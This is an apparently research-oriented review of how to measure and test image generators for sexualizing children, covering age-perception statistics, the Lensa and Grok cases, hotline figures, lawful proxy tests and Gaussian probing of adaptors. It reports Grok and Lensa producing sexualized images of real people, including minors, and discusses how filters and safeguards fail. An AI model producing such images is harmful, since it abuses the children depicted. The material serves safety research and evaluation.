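where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For women from Stable Diffusion, b is −1.10. JAM's errors for stated ages 10 to 19 imply a σ of about 2.4 years, and its errors over all ages imply about 4.8. The right value for people in their twenties is probably somewhere between.

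| Stated age | Share that looks under 18, σ = 2.4 | Share that looks under 18, σ = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 68% | 59% |
| 21 | 21% | 35% |
| 25 | 1% | 11% |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 1% |

These estimates come from one model and one software package, and real errors probably include more extreme cases than a normal distribution predicts. Still, 18 is clearly a bad choice and 21 isn't much better. If the average error is −2.1 years, as in the set judged to be 15.9, a stated age of 25 gives between 2% and 15%. A careful team would run a small pilot with clothed, ordinary portraits, estimate b and σ for its own model, and use them to choose the stated age.

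### What viewers made of the beauty prompts

The study of beauty prompts, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, used prompts that contained only words for adults. Tanvi Dinkar and her colleagues at Heriot-Watt University asked for a "man", a "woman" or a "non-binary person" with a certain appearance, sometimes adding a general word for age such as "youthful" or "elderly". They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, whose developers say they trained it only on safe-for-work images. Three people rated each of 1,200 images from the full set of 5,984. The raters were women and non-binary people aged 20 to 35 living in the United Kingdom.

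Raters put the person between 18 and 34 in 74% of cases and under 18 in 2.4%. With about 3,600 ratings, 2.4% is roughly 86 judgments that the person was a minor. Those judgments could cover anywhere from about 29 images, if all three raters always agreed, to about 86, if no two ever did. The prompts covered all adult ages, including words for old people, so the share would probably be higher in a study that concentrated on young adults.

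According to the abstract, 22% of the images contained explicit content. That figure is the share of ratings in the upper half of a six-point scale from "safe for work" to "not safe for work". The rating question covered both nudity and sexualization, so many of those ratings may refer to clothed people in suggestive pictures. Some images did contain nudity, which the researchers censored before publication.

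To design a lawful study, researchers need to know how many images looked both under 18 and sexual, but the published totals give each share separately. The two groups may overlap more than chance would predict. Images of non-binary people from negatively worded prompts looked younger than images of women, by a third to half of an age band, and raters also found them more sexual than images of women from neutral prompts. These are group averages, so they don't show that the youngest-looking images were the sexual ones. Dinkar and her colleagues could count the overlap from the ratings they already have, without generating more images.

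Any such count depends on how a team combines its raters' age estimates. Two or three of six raters may well have seen a minor in an image with an average estimate of 18.2, such as one of those reproduced from Stable Diffusion. A rule based on the average would classify that image as showing an adult, while a rule that excludes any image that even one rater placed under 18 would remove it. The stricter rule fits the law better, since a prosecutor needs to persuade a jury about one picture, not about an average. It also removes more images of whichever group the model makes look youngest, so a team that applies it should report how many images it removed from each group.

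## Counting sexualized images made from photographs of children

A researcher can also count the images an app's users have already made, without sending prompts or generating images herself. This observational design shows how a system behaves in ordinary use, including what it does with photographs of real children, which the experiments with text prompts did not cover. The drawback is that she cannot control what users request.

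The two best-known cases involve the apps Lensa and Grok. Lensa sexualized people who had not asked for it, but the evidence comes from only a few users. Researchers counted tens of thousands of Grok's images, but users had requested many of the sexual ones.

### Lensa and the childhood photographs

Lensa, a photo-editing app owned by Prisma Labs, went viral in late 2022 because of a new feature called Magic Avatars (Miltner, 2024, *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*). Users uploaded selfies, and the app used Stable Diffusion to turn them into fantasy portraits.

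Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review (December 2022) used an app to make 100 avatars of herself. Sixteen were topless, and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualized poses. Heikkilä has Asian heritage, and a colleague with Chinese heritage got similar results. A white female colleague got far fewer sexualized images. When Heikkilä told the app to treat her as a man, several pictures showed her clothed and in neutral poses, but some were still female nudes.

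Prisma Labs told MIT Technology Review that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders, and blamed the unfiltered web data used to train Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, which developed the model, said it had released Stable Diffusion with a safety filter that Lensa did not appear to have used. Heikkilä's result therefore probably came from a generator running without its filter.

Olivia Snow tested the Lensa app for WIRED with photographs of herself as a child. Lensa's terms said "no kids, adults only", according to her article, as quoted in Mind Matters' *The Lensa Magic Avatar Feature Needs Attention* (2023). The app also asked users to confirm that they were adults. *Avatars Gone Wild* reports that Snow uploaded portraits of her face and the app returned sexualized images of her younger self. The app had also produced nudes from pictures of her at academic conferences.

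One such result proves that the app could sexualize a child's photograph without a sexual request, and that neither the terms nor the age confirmation prevented it. It doesn't show how often this happened, or whether the app would have sexualized a boy's photographs less. Journalists ran these tests after users complained, and users who got ordinary avatars had less reason to write about them.

Heikkilä's 30 sexualized avatars out of 100 look more like a rate. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 40%, but it applies only to further avatars from the same selfies. Her white colleague's results suggest that rates differ greatly between users. If each user supplies m images, a sample of n images is worth about

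n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ measures how alike one user's images are, from 0 to 1. With ten users, 100 avatars each and a ρ of 0.2, the 1,000 avatars are worth only about 48. A good study of Lensa would have asked many randomly chosen users for all their avatars, including the dull ones.

A researcher repeating Snow's test should not assume that she is free to use her own childhood pictures. The US definition of an identifiable minor can include an adult if someone used a picture of her as a child to make the image.

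### The Grok episode

Outsiders could count Grok's images because the chatbot posted them publicly on X, the social network that xAI owns. A user could reply to someone's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok's account would post the edited picture. X added a one-click editing feature in late December 2025. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

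X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ on the date), and on 14 January it restricted edits that undress people. Conger and colleagues found that these limits did not extend to Grok's own app and website.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, lists the main official responses. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Ofcom and California's attorney general followed within two weeks. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. India ordered X to remove unlawful content and review Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. None of these steps was a ruling that xAI had broken the law.

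In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that researchers had told WIRED that new filters on Grok seemed to have reduced undressing edits of real people. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026), relying on the New York Times, reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok had enabled users to generate CSAM. Both reports could be right, since undressing edits can become rarer on X while Grok remains able to produce abuse images.

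### How the teams counted

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) has the clearest sampling frame, the list of images from which a sample is drawn. The center, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report, also covers 20,000 images, requested by 8,500 users. Bouchaud did not filter them by content but does not describe them as a random sample.

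| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Bouchaud, AI Forensics | Conger and colleagues, New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January |
| Images analyzed | 20,000, random | 20,000, no content filter | 525,000 |
| What counted as sexualized | Photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with certain other sexual content | "Minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini | Software judged an image of a woman to be sexual |
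| Share sexualized | 65% | 53% | At least 41%, women only |
| How the team identified children | Software, then people who confirmed that the person was clearly under 18 | Google's Gemini model estimated an age of 18 or younger, then a manual check | No separate count |
| Sexualized images of children | 101 | 30, all of girls or young women | No separate count |

The shares differ partly because the teams counted different things. The center counted an ordinary beach picture as sexualized if it was photorealistic, so its 65% is not the share of explicit images. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, Elon Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This could be true even if the center classified all 101 of its images correctly, because the category doesn't require nudity.

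Estimates also depend on the period they cover. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour during one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The center's estimate of 190 a minute, or 11,400 an hour, is an average over 11 days. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap, but the day Oh measured may also have been busier or quieter than average.

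Bouchaud found that 2% of images, about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. This figure is misleading as a measure of sexualized images because it includes harmless ones. Only 30 showed a girl or young woman in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with the center's 0.5%. AI Forensics later restated the 2% as people appearing "under 18", but Bouchaud's group also includes people who looked 18, which is legally an adult age.

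To compare how often girls and boys are sexualized, a researcher needs the number of ordinary pictures of each as well as the sexualized ones. Bouchaud's numbers also illustrate why. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, a ratio of more than four to one, but 74% of the pictures with people in them showed women. About 60% of the pictures of women showed minimal attire, compared with about 40% of the pictures of everyone else, so the ratio of the rates is only about 1.5 to one. This is approximate, since a picture can show several people.

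### From 101 images to 23,000

The center estimated that Grok had made 23,338 sexualized images of children. To get from a sample to a total, a researcher multiplies the share in the sample by the number of images in the population:

T = N × c/n,

where N is the number of images in the population, n is the sample size and c is the number counted. Here, N is about 4.62 million, so each of the 20,000 sampled images represents about 231 on X. The Wilson interval for 101 out of 20,000 runs from 0.42% to 0.61%, which puts the total between about 19,200 and 28,300.

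This interval assumes that the center judged every age correctly. Let f be the number of adults among the 101, and m the number of minors among the sexualized images that the center classed as adult. The total is then

T = N × (c − f + m)/n.

The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, of which 12,894 were not in the child category. Even a small error rate among those 12,894 changes the result more than random sampling error does.

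| Assumption | Children in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All ages judged correctly | 101 | 23,000 |
| A fifth of the 101 were adults | 81 | 19,000 |
| 0.5% of the other sexualized images showed minors | 165 | 38,000 |
| 1% of the other sexualized images showed minors | 230 | 53,000 |

The center's method is more likely to miss minors than to include adults by mistake. People checked the images that software had flagged as showing children, which removes adults from the count but doesn't recover minors the software missed. The rule that a person must be "clearly" under 18 also leaves out many older teenagers. In Bouchaud's sample, Gemini put the median age of the women at 22.5, so errors of a few years could change whether many images are counted as showing minors. Under the center's broad definition of sexualized, the true total is therefore more likely to be above 23,000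 than below it.

Unlike a synthetic portrait, an edited photograph of a real person shows someone with an actual age. A 17-year-old who looks 21 is still a minor, and an observer rating the picture can't tell that without knowing who she is.

The center could narrow the uncertainty by having people check a random sample of the images classed as adult. If they checked 1,000 and found ten that showed minors, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the estimated total from roughly 40,000 to 78,000. This would show that the published total was too low, but the range would still be wide. The checks would also require people to view more images that might be illegal.

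The total is the number of images, not children. Several of the cases Bouchaud describes came from the same original post, so one girl can account for many images.

### What users asked for

A study of bias needs the rate of sexualization when nobody requested it. The share of sexualized images among those posted is

S = qa + (1 − q)u,

where q is the share of images that came from sexual requests, a is the share of those that were sexualized, and u is the share sexualized among the rest. The counts give S, but u is the measure of bias. If S is 65%, it is possible that 65% of the images came from sexual requests and that Grok never sexualized anyone unasked. It is equally possible that half came from sexual requests, all of which succeeded, and that Grok sexualized 30% of the others.

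The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect prompts or original photographs, so its data can't show whether an edit added sexual content. The original might already have shown someone in swimwear, in which case the edit may have added nothing sexual. A study of edited photographs should score the original and the result the same way and report the change.

Most of the cases involving minors that Bouchaud describes would allow a better comparison. Teenagers, mostly girls, had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, and other users then asked for sexualized versions. Grok complied in every example given. A researcher could compare the pictures Grok returned for the harmless and sexual requests about the same photograph. One group of coders would classify the requests without seeing the pictures, and another would score the pictures without seeing the requests. Doing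 this separately for girls and boys would give an estimate of u for each. Bouchaud did not score the results of the harmless requests separately, so the report does not show whether Grok sexualized girls by default.

If the researcher collected only posted images, even this comparison would leave out requests that Grok refused, so she could not calculate a rate per request.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to less than 10% by 13 or 14 January, according to AI Forensics. New safeguards are a likely reason, but the users had also changed. Verified users made 22% of the images before X introduced its paywall and virtually all of them afterwards, and they may have asked for different things. Some users may also have moved to Grok's app and website, and a sample of public posts would not include images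 made there.

### What hotline counts measure

The largest official-looking counts come from hotlines such as the IWF. Its analysts assess reports from the public, companies and police, and it runs its own searches. In the first half of 2026, the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated still images that met the legal definition of CSAM, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

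The newspaper reports that the majority "depicted girls and children aged seven to 13". The phrase seems to combine separate findings about sex and age, so it should not be read as a count of girls aged 7 to 13.

The newspaper reports that the six-month count of 6,310 images is 40% higher than the count for all of 2025. The increase is closer to 38% when measured against the 4,586 images in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of 8,029, but this includes videos, so comparing it with 6,310 would wrongly suggest that six months had produced fewer images than the year before.

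Girls accounted for 97% of the AI images the IWF recorded by sex in 2025. It would be easy to cite this as evidence that generators sexualize girls far more than boys, but the ratio of girls to boys in a hotline's records is the product of three other ratios:

- how often offenders try to make images of girls compared with boys;
- how often those attempts succeed;
- how likely the hotline is to find the results.

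The count can't show how often any model sexualizes girls unasked. If offenders tried to make images of girls 32 times as often as images of boys, the records could show 97% girls even if the generator treated girls and boys alike. The count also includes only images that met a criminal threshold, so it leaves out the suggestive but lawful images that make up much of a bias rate and the ordinary portraits needed for the denominator.

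The IWF warns that the same child can appear repeatedly and that some creators generate large sets of images of one child. If one person made 500 images and the IWF found them all, those images would make up about 8% of the half-year total. The age figures may partly reflect the limits of the generators, since the IWF suggests that some produce younger children more easily than children in early puberty.

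Detection is also getting harder. IWF analysts used to recognize many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 they also saw AI images that resembled grainy, poorly lit photographs. The IWF recorded 449,298 abuse images that year and identified about 1% of them as AI-generated. If 1% of the rest were AI images that analysts mistook for photographs, the true AI count would be nearly double the recorded one. A yearly increase can come from more offending, more searching or better recognition, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

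Report Remove, a UK service for under-18s, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images were made with ordinary editing software, and a child has to know that an image exists and be willing to report it. The number is therefore better evidence of reported harm than of how any generator behaves.

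### The risk in collecting public images

Platforms can make this kind of research difficult. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Conger and colleagues. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that the European Commission fined X €120 million at the end of 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The New York Times got its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts. A team using such a supplier should find out which posts are missing, because a random sample of an incomplete list can still be biased.

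Criminal law poses a greater risk. Downloading an illegal image can count as possessing it, even if the post is public, and in Britain it can also count as making it. At the center's rate, a random sample of 20,000 Grok images would include about 100 sexualized images of children, some of which could be illegal, especially in Britain. The researcher can't know beforehand which images she will get.

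The Center for Countering Digital Hate says its researchers took steps to avoid accessing or reviewing CSAM. If such steps exclude explicit images before anyone judges the person's age, the count of children will omit the most serious cases. A team that excludes images this way should report how many. Bouchaud examined and documented the images of apparent minors by hand but did not publish them. In later work on 2,000 user conversations with Grok, AI Forensics reported images of suspected minors to French regulators and Point de Contact, a French hotline that identifies and reports CSAM.

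Using Gemini to estimate ages automatically means sending each image to Google, which could count as distribution if the image is illegal and might lead Google to report the sender. Running a classifier on the team's own computer avoids this, but the team would still possess the images. Hash matching would identify known abuse images but not new ones generated by Grok.

The researcher could save only the addresses of the posts and the text of the requests, then ask a hotline that can legally view the pictures to score them. This would have to happen quickly, because by 15 January, a week after the center's sampling period ended, only 29% of the images were still available on X, according to The Independent.

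## Testing with adults and with harmless stand-in concepts

Researchers who collect images from a platform can't control the prompts, so they have to generate images themselves if they want that control. Three designs aim to let them do this without producing anything illegal. They can compare images of women with images of men, test separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw naked adults, or ask for children combined with something harmless, such as glasses.

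Testers need to use adults or harmless stand-in concepts because hardly anyone may legally test directly. In the United States, only law enforcement can legally generate CSAM, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn. Police forces may lack the money or expertise to assess models, and hotlines such as NCMEC can legally hold abuse images but not generate them. Developers report that they either test "proxy concepts" or avoid such testing.

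| Design | What the tester generates | What she wants to know | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-only comparison | Women and men at clearly adult ages | How much more often the model sexualizes girls than boys | The gap between women and men resembles the gap between girls and boys |
| Separate-capability test | Children in ordinary scenes and, separately, naked adults | Whether the model can make sexual images of children | A model that can draw both can combine them |
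| Stand-in concept | Children with a harmless attribute | How hard it is to make sexual images of children | The model combines the harmless attribute with children about as easily as it would sexual content |

Of the three, only the comparison using adults is about bias. The other two are about misuse, so they can't show whether a model sexualizes girls when nobody asks it to.

### Comparing women with men

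The adult-only comparison repeats the girl–boy experiment with people who are clearly grown up. The researcher would:

1. choose stated ages far enough above 18 that few subjects look underage, which rules out 18 and probably 21;
2. write several versions of an ordinary prompt, changing only the word "woman" or "man";
3. generate equal numbers of images for both at each age, and record every refusal;
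4. remove any image in which even one rater sees a minor, and report how many came from each group;
5. have people rate the remaining images for sexualization.

The gap at stated age a is

G(a) = w(a) − m(a),

where w and m are the shares of images of women and men that raters class as sexualized.

The main advantage of testing with adults is that people can look at the pictures. They can measure the classifier's errors separately for women and men, and another team can rescore the same files later. Neither was possible for the images of minors in the 2022 experiment. Doh and colleagues came close to this design when they compared women and men, but their prompts gave no ages.

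The design assumes that whatever makes a model sexualize women also makes it sexualize girls. This is plausible, since both tendencies probably come largely from the same web captions. But the adult gap could overstate the gap for girls if a developer has added safeguards that apply only to children. It could also understate that gap if a developer has tuned the model to dress adults modestly without changing what it associates with the word "girl", which never appears in the adult prompts.

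If a model sexualizes women much more than men, that is a reason to suspect it also sexualizes girls more than boys. A small gap between women and men is only weak evidence against this. The strength of that evidence depends on what the developer did to the model, which outsiders rarely know in detail.

### Why the adult trend should stop at 18

If the gap changes steadily with age, it is tempting to extend the trend to children. Suppose a researcher measures the gap at 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45, with 400 images of each sex at each age, and the model sexualizes about 10% of the women and 3% of the men. She could fit a straight line and read off a value for age 14. The standard error of that estimate is

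s √(1/k + (a₀ − ā)²/Σ(aᵢ − ā)²),

where s is the standard error of the gap at one age (here about 1.7 percentage points), k is the number of ages, ā is their average and a₀ is the age she wants to predict. The margin of error comes to about 5 points either way.

The formula assumes that the line stays straight. In the 2022 experiment, however, VQGAN-CLIP's rate for girls dropped between 17 and 18, where adult data would begin, and a line through adult ages could not have predicted that drop.

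There is good reason to expect a break at 18. A model learns from captions, and phrases containing "17" may have quite different associations from those containing "18". Developers also treat 18 as a boundary when they filter training data or decide which requests to refuse.

Filtering children out of the training data can change how a model draws adults. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models 50 times with the single word "mother" and 50 times with "woman". Models trained without most images of children drew mothers whom raters judged older. On one of the two datasets, these models also drew mothers and women in a more stylized way, for example as paintings.

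The filter's mistakes may explain part of this. In a test on pictures of people, it wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that had no child in them. When the team used a more precise filter, mothers no longer looked significantly older on one dataset, but they became more stylized on the other.

An adult comparison can therefore reflect what a developer did with photographs of children. If one company filtered them out and another didn't, their models could draw young women differently even if both models depicted girls the same way. A trend across adult ages could also come from the filter. The researcher can report that a model sexualized women aged 25 to 45 more often than men of the same ages, but she shouldn't use that result to estimate a rate for 14-year-olds.

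### Checking two abilities separately

The separate-capability test asks whether a model has the ingredients for a sexual image of a child, without asking it to combine them. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the idea in its report AI 100-4 (2024) as a potential way around the legal problems of red-teaming. In practice, a tester would:

1. ask for children in ordinary, clothed scenes, and check that the results look like photographs of children;
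2. ask for adult nudity, in prompts that don't mention children;
3. ask for unusual combinations of harmless things, to see how well the model combines concepts it has probably not seen together;
4. if the model succeeds at all three, treat it as possibly able to produce sexual images of children.

NIST concludes only that a model that passes all three checks "may be able to generate photorealistic sexual images of children", and says that how far testers can rely on this is "still an area of ongoing research".

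Mithani reports a stronger claim from Thorn, that a model that can create an image of a child and an image of a nude adult is capable of generating sexual pictures of children. This version omits the check on combining other concepts and replaces "may be able" with "is capable", but it is Mithani's summary, and Thorn's own guidance may be worded more cautiously.

The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from an association of technology companies, recommends that experts help decide which risks "require the use of lawful proxies or adjacent scenarios", but it doesn't name this test.

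Kale and colleagues ran a small experiment to test the assumption behind the design, that a model can combine two attributes that appear only separately in its training data. They trained image generators on photographs of blond people and photographs of people wearing eyeglasses, with no photograph showing both. Given enough training data, the models could still generate blond people in glasses. But hair color and glasses are an easy pair, because both appear in similar pictures of faces and neither changes much else in the picture. A sexual image may differ from an ordinary picture of a child in pose, setting and body, so that combination could be harder.

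The test can be wrong in both directions. A model may draw children and naked adults well but fail to combine them, because its developer trained it not to or because a filter blocks the result. The test can't show whether either safeguard works, since the tester never makes the request it is meant to stop. She can report that the model needs a safeguard, but not that the finished product produces abuse images.

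Tests may also miss an ability that a model has. If 300 requests for adult nudity produce no nude images, the true success rate could still be close to 1%, and an offender can make many more than 300 attempts. Stable Diffusion 2, for example, could still produce explicit pictures despite its filtered training data.

Many models can draw children, and many openly released ones can draw naked adults. The test would put all of these in the same category, so it can't rank them. It also gives no rate that a developer could track from one version to the next. The test is most useful before release, when a developer has to decide whether to remove one of the two abilities or build a safeguard against combining them.

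The request for adult nudity is also the most legally dangerous step, because a model can return someone who looks younger than the age in the prompt. A researcher studying bias may want ages close to 18, but the exact age doesn't matter here. A tester can ask for people in their fifties and stop as soon as she has a clear answer.

### Putting glasses in place of sexual content

A stand-in test combines two concepts but replaces the sexual one with a harmless one. Creţu and colleagues asked for images of a child wearing glasses to test whether removing children from the training data would stop a model from producing CSAM. They chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognizable a person is and whether viewers perceive that person as a child, but they don't raise ethical concerns.

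The experiment had four steps:

1. The team took two public collections of captioned images and trained one model on each.
2. It used software to remove most images of children from both collections, then trained new models by the same procedure.
3. It asked all the models for children wearing glasses.
4. Human raters judged whether each image showed a child wearing glasses, how old the child looked, and whether the picture looked like a photograph.

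If r is the chance of success on one attempt and α is the desired chance of at least one success, the number of attempts a person needs is

Q = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r),

rounded up. Even after the filter had removed up to about 94% of the images of children, a person needed at most 12 prompts to get a child wearing glasses with high probability. If "high" means 95%, the chance of success on each attempt was at least 22%. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data, with the methods now available, gives limited protection against misuse.

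The conclusion depends on the assumption that sexual content would behave like glasses. The team acknowledges that it can't confirm this because the only direct test would be illegal. It also notes that nearly all the experiment's images show faces, many don't show bodies, and any visible bodies are clothed, whereas abuse images can lack faces and involve poses that the experiment never tested.

Ordinary photographs include many children who wear glasses, so the full training collection probably contains the exact combination being tested. The filtered collections may contain it too, in images the filter missed. Some of the filtered models' success could therefore come from memorized images rather than from combining two concepts. Kale and colleagues avoided this problem by making sure that no training image showed both attributes, though their experiment involved no children.

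Because of these differences, 12 is not an estimate of how many prompts someone would need to get an illegal image. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is more reliable, since both were tested on the same task and differed only in their training data. If the filter barely slows down requests for glasses, it probably would not stop other combinations, unless sexual content depends much more on the images the filter removed.

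Commercial products often have safeguards against sexual content, but no company tries to stop users from generating images of children wearing glasses. A stand-in test therefore doesn't trigger the safeguards that matter most for the forbidden request, and measures only what the underlying model can do.

A researcher could partly check the assumption with adults by measuring, for several models, how easily each one puts glasses on people who are clearly adults and how easily it draws such people nude. If models that are good at one are no better than average at the other, glasses are a poor stand-in even for adults, and there is little reason to trust them for children. If models that are good at one also tend to be good at the other, that would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the same holds for children.

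Using several stand-ins would also help, ideally including one that changes the whole body or the setting. Creţu and colleagues warn that more complex concepts might require larger training datasets, because the unfiltered model has to be able to generate the combination.

### When a refusal test produces an illegal image

A tester can measure how a model handles requests for the forbidden images by sending requests it ought to refuse and reporting the share it refuses. This avoids making any images only if the model refuses every time. If it complies even once, the tester may have produced an illegal image, which is now on her computer.

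Suppose she sends 300 such requests to a model that refuses 99% of them, and each failure returns an illegal image. On average, she would get three illegal images. She would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one and about a 58% chance of getting three or more. The US defence covers only fewer than three images.

A better safeguard does not solve this problem, because measuring a lower failure rate takes more requests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in 1,000 gets through, a tester must send about 3,000 requests and have all of them refused.

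Prompting a model for CSAM can be illegal even if the model refuses every request, because US law also punishes attempts. Kale and colleagues state flatly that directly prompting for AI-generated CSAM is illegal in the United States.

A system may also refuse a request after the model has already made the image. Some systems check the prompt before generating anything, while others generate a picture and then inspect it. Stable Diffusion's filter inspects the finished picture and returns a black image if it blocks it. If the tester runs the model herself, the blocked picture has existed on her own machine, at least briefly.

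NIST describes a minimal form of red-teaming in which testers collect prompts that people are known to have used to try to make abuse images, and see how the system responds. This tests whether the system refuses, and NIST warns that red-teaming may generate CSAM.

A developer can reduce the risk of generating an illegal image by sending the prompts only to the text filter, with the image generator disconnected, so that a prompt the filter misses produces no image. This tests the filter but not any later safeguards, and an outsider with access only to the finished product can't do it. An outsider can count refusals of ordinary requests for images of girls and boys, which would show whether the product treats them differently. But that is a direct test of bias, with the same risk of an unexpected illegal image.

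The Tech Coalition warns that even lawful tests can unexpectedly produce content that a company has to report. Because no choice of prompts rules this out, a team using any of these designs needs a procedure for handling illegal images before it generates any images.

### What the tests miss about real misuse

Lawful tests may also miss real patterns of misuse, a problem that seven UK police practitioners report in an Edinburgh study. Seven people can't show how much the tests miss, but Kale and colleagues raise much the same concern from the developers' side. They warn that red-teamers' prompts may not reflect what offenders do, and that most organizations lack the data to find out. They also point out that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which users can modify. A test of a company's website, or of a model as its developer released it, would miss what people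 do with modified copies.

The Tech Coalition accepts that fixed prompt lists and laboratory conditions can miss new threats, and that the law limits what testers can learn, but argues that testing still gives useful information about weaknesses. If a tester using only lawful methods gets past a safeguard, an offender without those limits can do at least as well, so the tester's result is a lower bound on the problem.

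Creţu and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure. A defence that someone can defeat in a handful of attempts isn't good enough, but one that takes thousands may still be inadequate, because offenders can be patient, rent computing power and share the cost. This makes it much easier to show by testing that a safeguard fails than to show that it works.

The lower-bound argument applies only to what the tester measured. Needing twelve prompts to get an image of a child wearing glasses doesn't set a minimum or maximum for sexual content, which could be easier or harder to combine with children. Similarly, a 7-point gap between women and men is not a lower bound on the gap between girls and boys.

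Failure counts need similar care. In the Tech Coalition's example, 500 harmful outputs could come from 1,000 attempts, a failure rate of 50%, or from 10 million, a rate of 0.005%. Expert red-teamers also choose prompts that they think will produce harmful outputs, so their success rate doesn't describe ordinary use. The Tech Coalition's members benefit if the public reads high failure counts leniently, but the arithmetic in its example is correct.

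Better information about offenders would address some of the police practitioners' criticism. Kale and colleagues recommend that AI companies share data on misuse of their platforms with outside evaluators before releasing a model. Evaluators could then choose stand-ins that resemble real misuse more closely than glasses do, though each company would still decide what to share.

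## Inspecting models and training data without generating images

A stand-in test still produces pictures, and one of them could be illegal. A researcher can avoid that risk by studying a model's internal numbers or training data instead of its output.

Two recent techniques detect models that someone has specialized for CSAM. An older technique, the embedding association test, measures bias. Audits of training data have mostly looked for illegal images, but they could also help explain why a model sexualizes girls.

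### Probing a model with random noise

In July 2026, MIT announced Gaussian probing, a technique for finding out whether someone has adapted an image generator to produce CSAM. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique. The team came from MIT, Boston University and Thorn.

The technique examines adaptors, small files that change what an image generator produces. People make them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of numbers to add to the original model without changing the model itself. Most adaptors are harmless, such as one that imitates watercolors, but offenders use some to make abuse images, sometimes of a particular child. Platforms such as CivitAI and Hugging Face host many adaptors, and in many countries the platforms can't legally test a suspicious one by generating images with it.

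Gaussian probing works like this:

1. The tester loads the adaptor into the base model it was made for.
2. The program draws samples of random noise, using the same samples for every adaptor.
3. The denoising network works on each sample for 30 steps without a prompt. At each step, the program records the activations, which are the numbers that a chosen layer inside the network produces.
4. The program averages the activations over all steps and samples.
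5. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors whose purpose is known, sorts the average into one of three groups: ordinary, adult sexual or CSAM.

The average is

Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ),

where Δ is the adaptor, νⱼ is one of m noise samples, T is the number of steps and Hₜ is the set of activations at step t. If two adaptors use the same base model, a difference between their averages comes from the adaptors.

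The tester needs the weights (the numbers that define a model) for both the base model and the adaptor. An outsider therefore can't use this technique on a closed product such as Grok, although the company that owns it could.

*New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Zewe's announcement for MIT, quotes lead researcher Vinith Suriyakumar as saying the team never runs the model "all the way to the end". Stopping early matters legally because each denoising step brings the noise closer to a picture, and US law also covers stored data that a computer can turn into an image. A team copying the method should save only the averaged activations and review with a lawyer how far its program runs.

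Suriyakumar and colleagues also advise caution about choosing the noise to make the classifier more accurate. The chosen noise might lead the model toward an illegal image, and a court might treat the choice as intent to generate one.

### What "100 percent accuracy" means

MIT's announcement says the technique identified models adapted to generate CSAM with "100 percent accuracy". That figure is the technique's recall, the share of CSAM adaptors it caught. The technique also wrongly flagged some ordinary adaptors, so its overall accuracy was below 100%.

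Organizations with legal authority to keep CSAM adaptors gave the team a way to test them. The team did not make or hold any itself. The ordinary and adult adaptors, about 1,000 in all, came from CivitAI.

| Base model | CSAM adaptors | Caught | 95% interval for recall | Ordinary adaptors flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 82–100% | Under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | 90–100% | Under 1% |
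| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 95–100% | 4.21% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, which assume the adaptors are independent. If one offender made several of them, the true uncertainty is greater. FLUX may have had the most false alarms because the team could use only four noise samples with it, compared with 512 for the other two models.

The technique also flagged about 2–4% of the adult adaptors as CSAM. Some of these flags may be correct, since people who upload adaptors don't always disclose what they trained them on. The paper presents the results as evidence that the groups can be separated, and explicitly doesn't claim near-perfect detection in real use.

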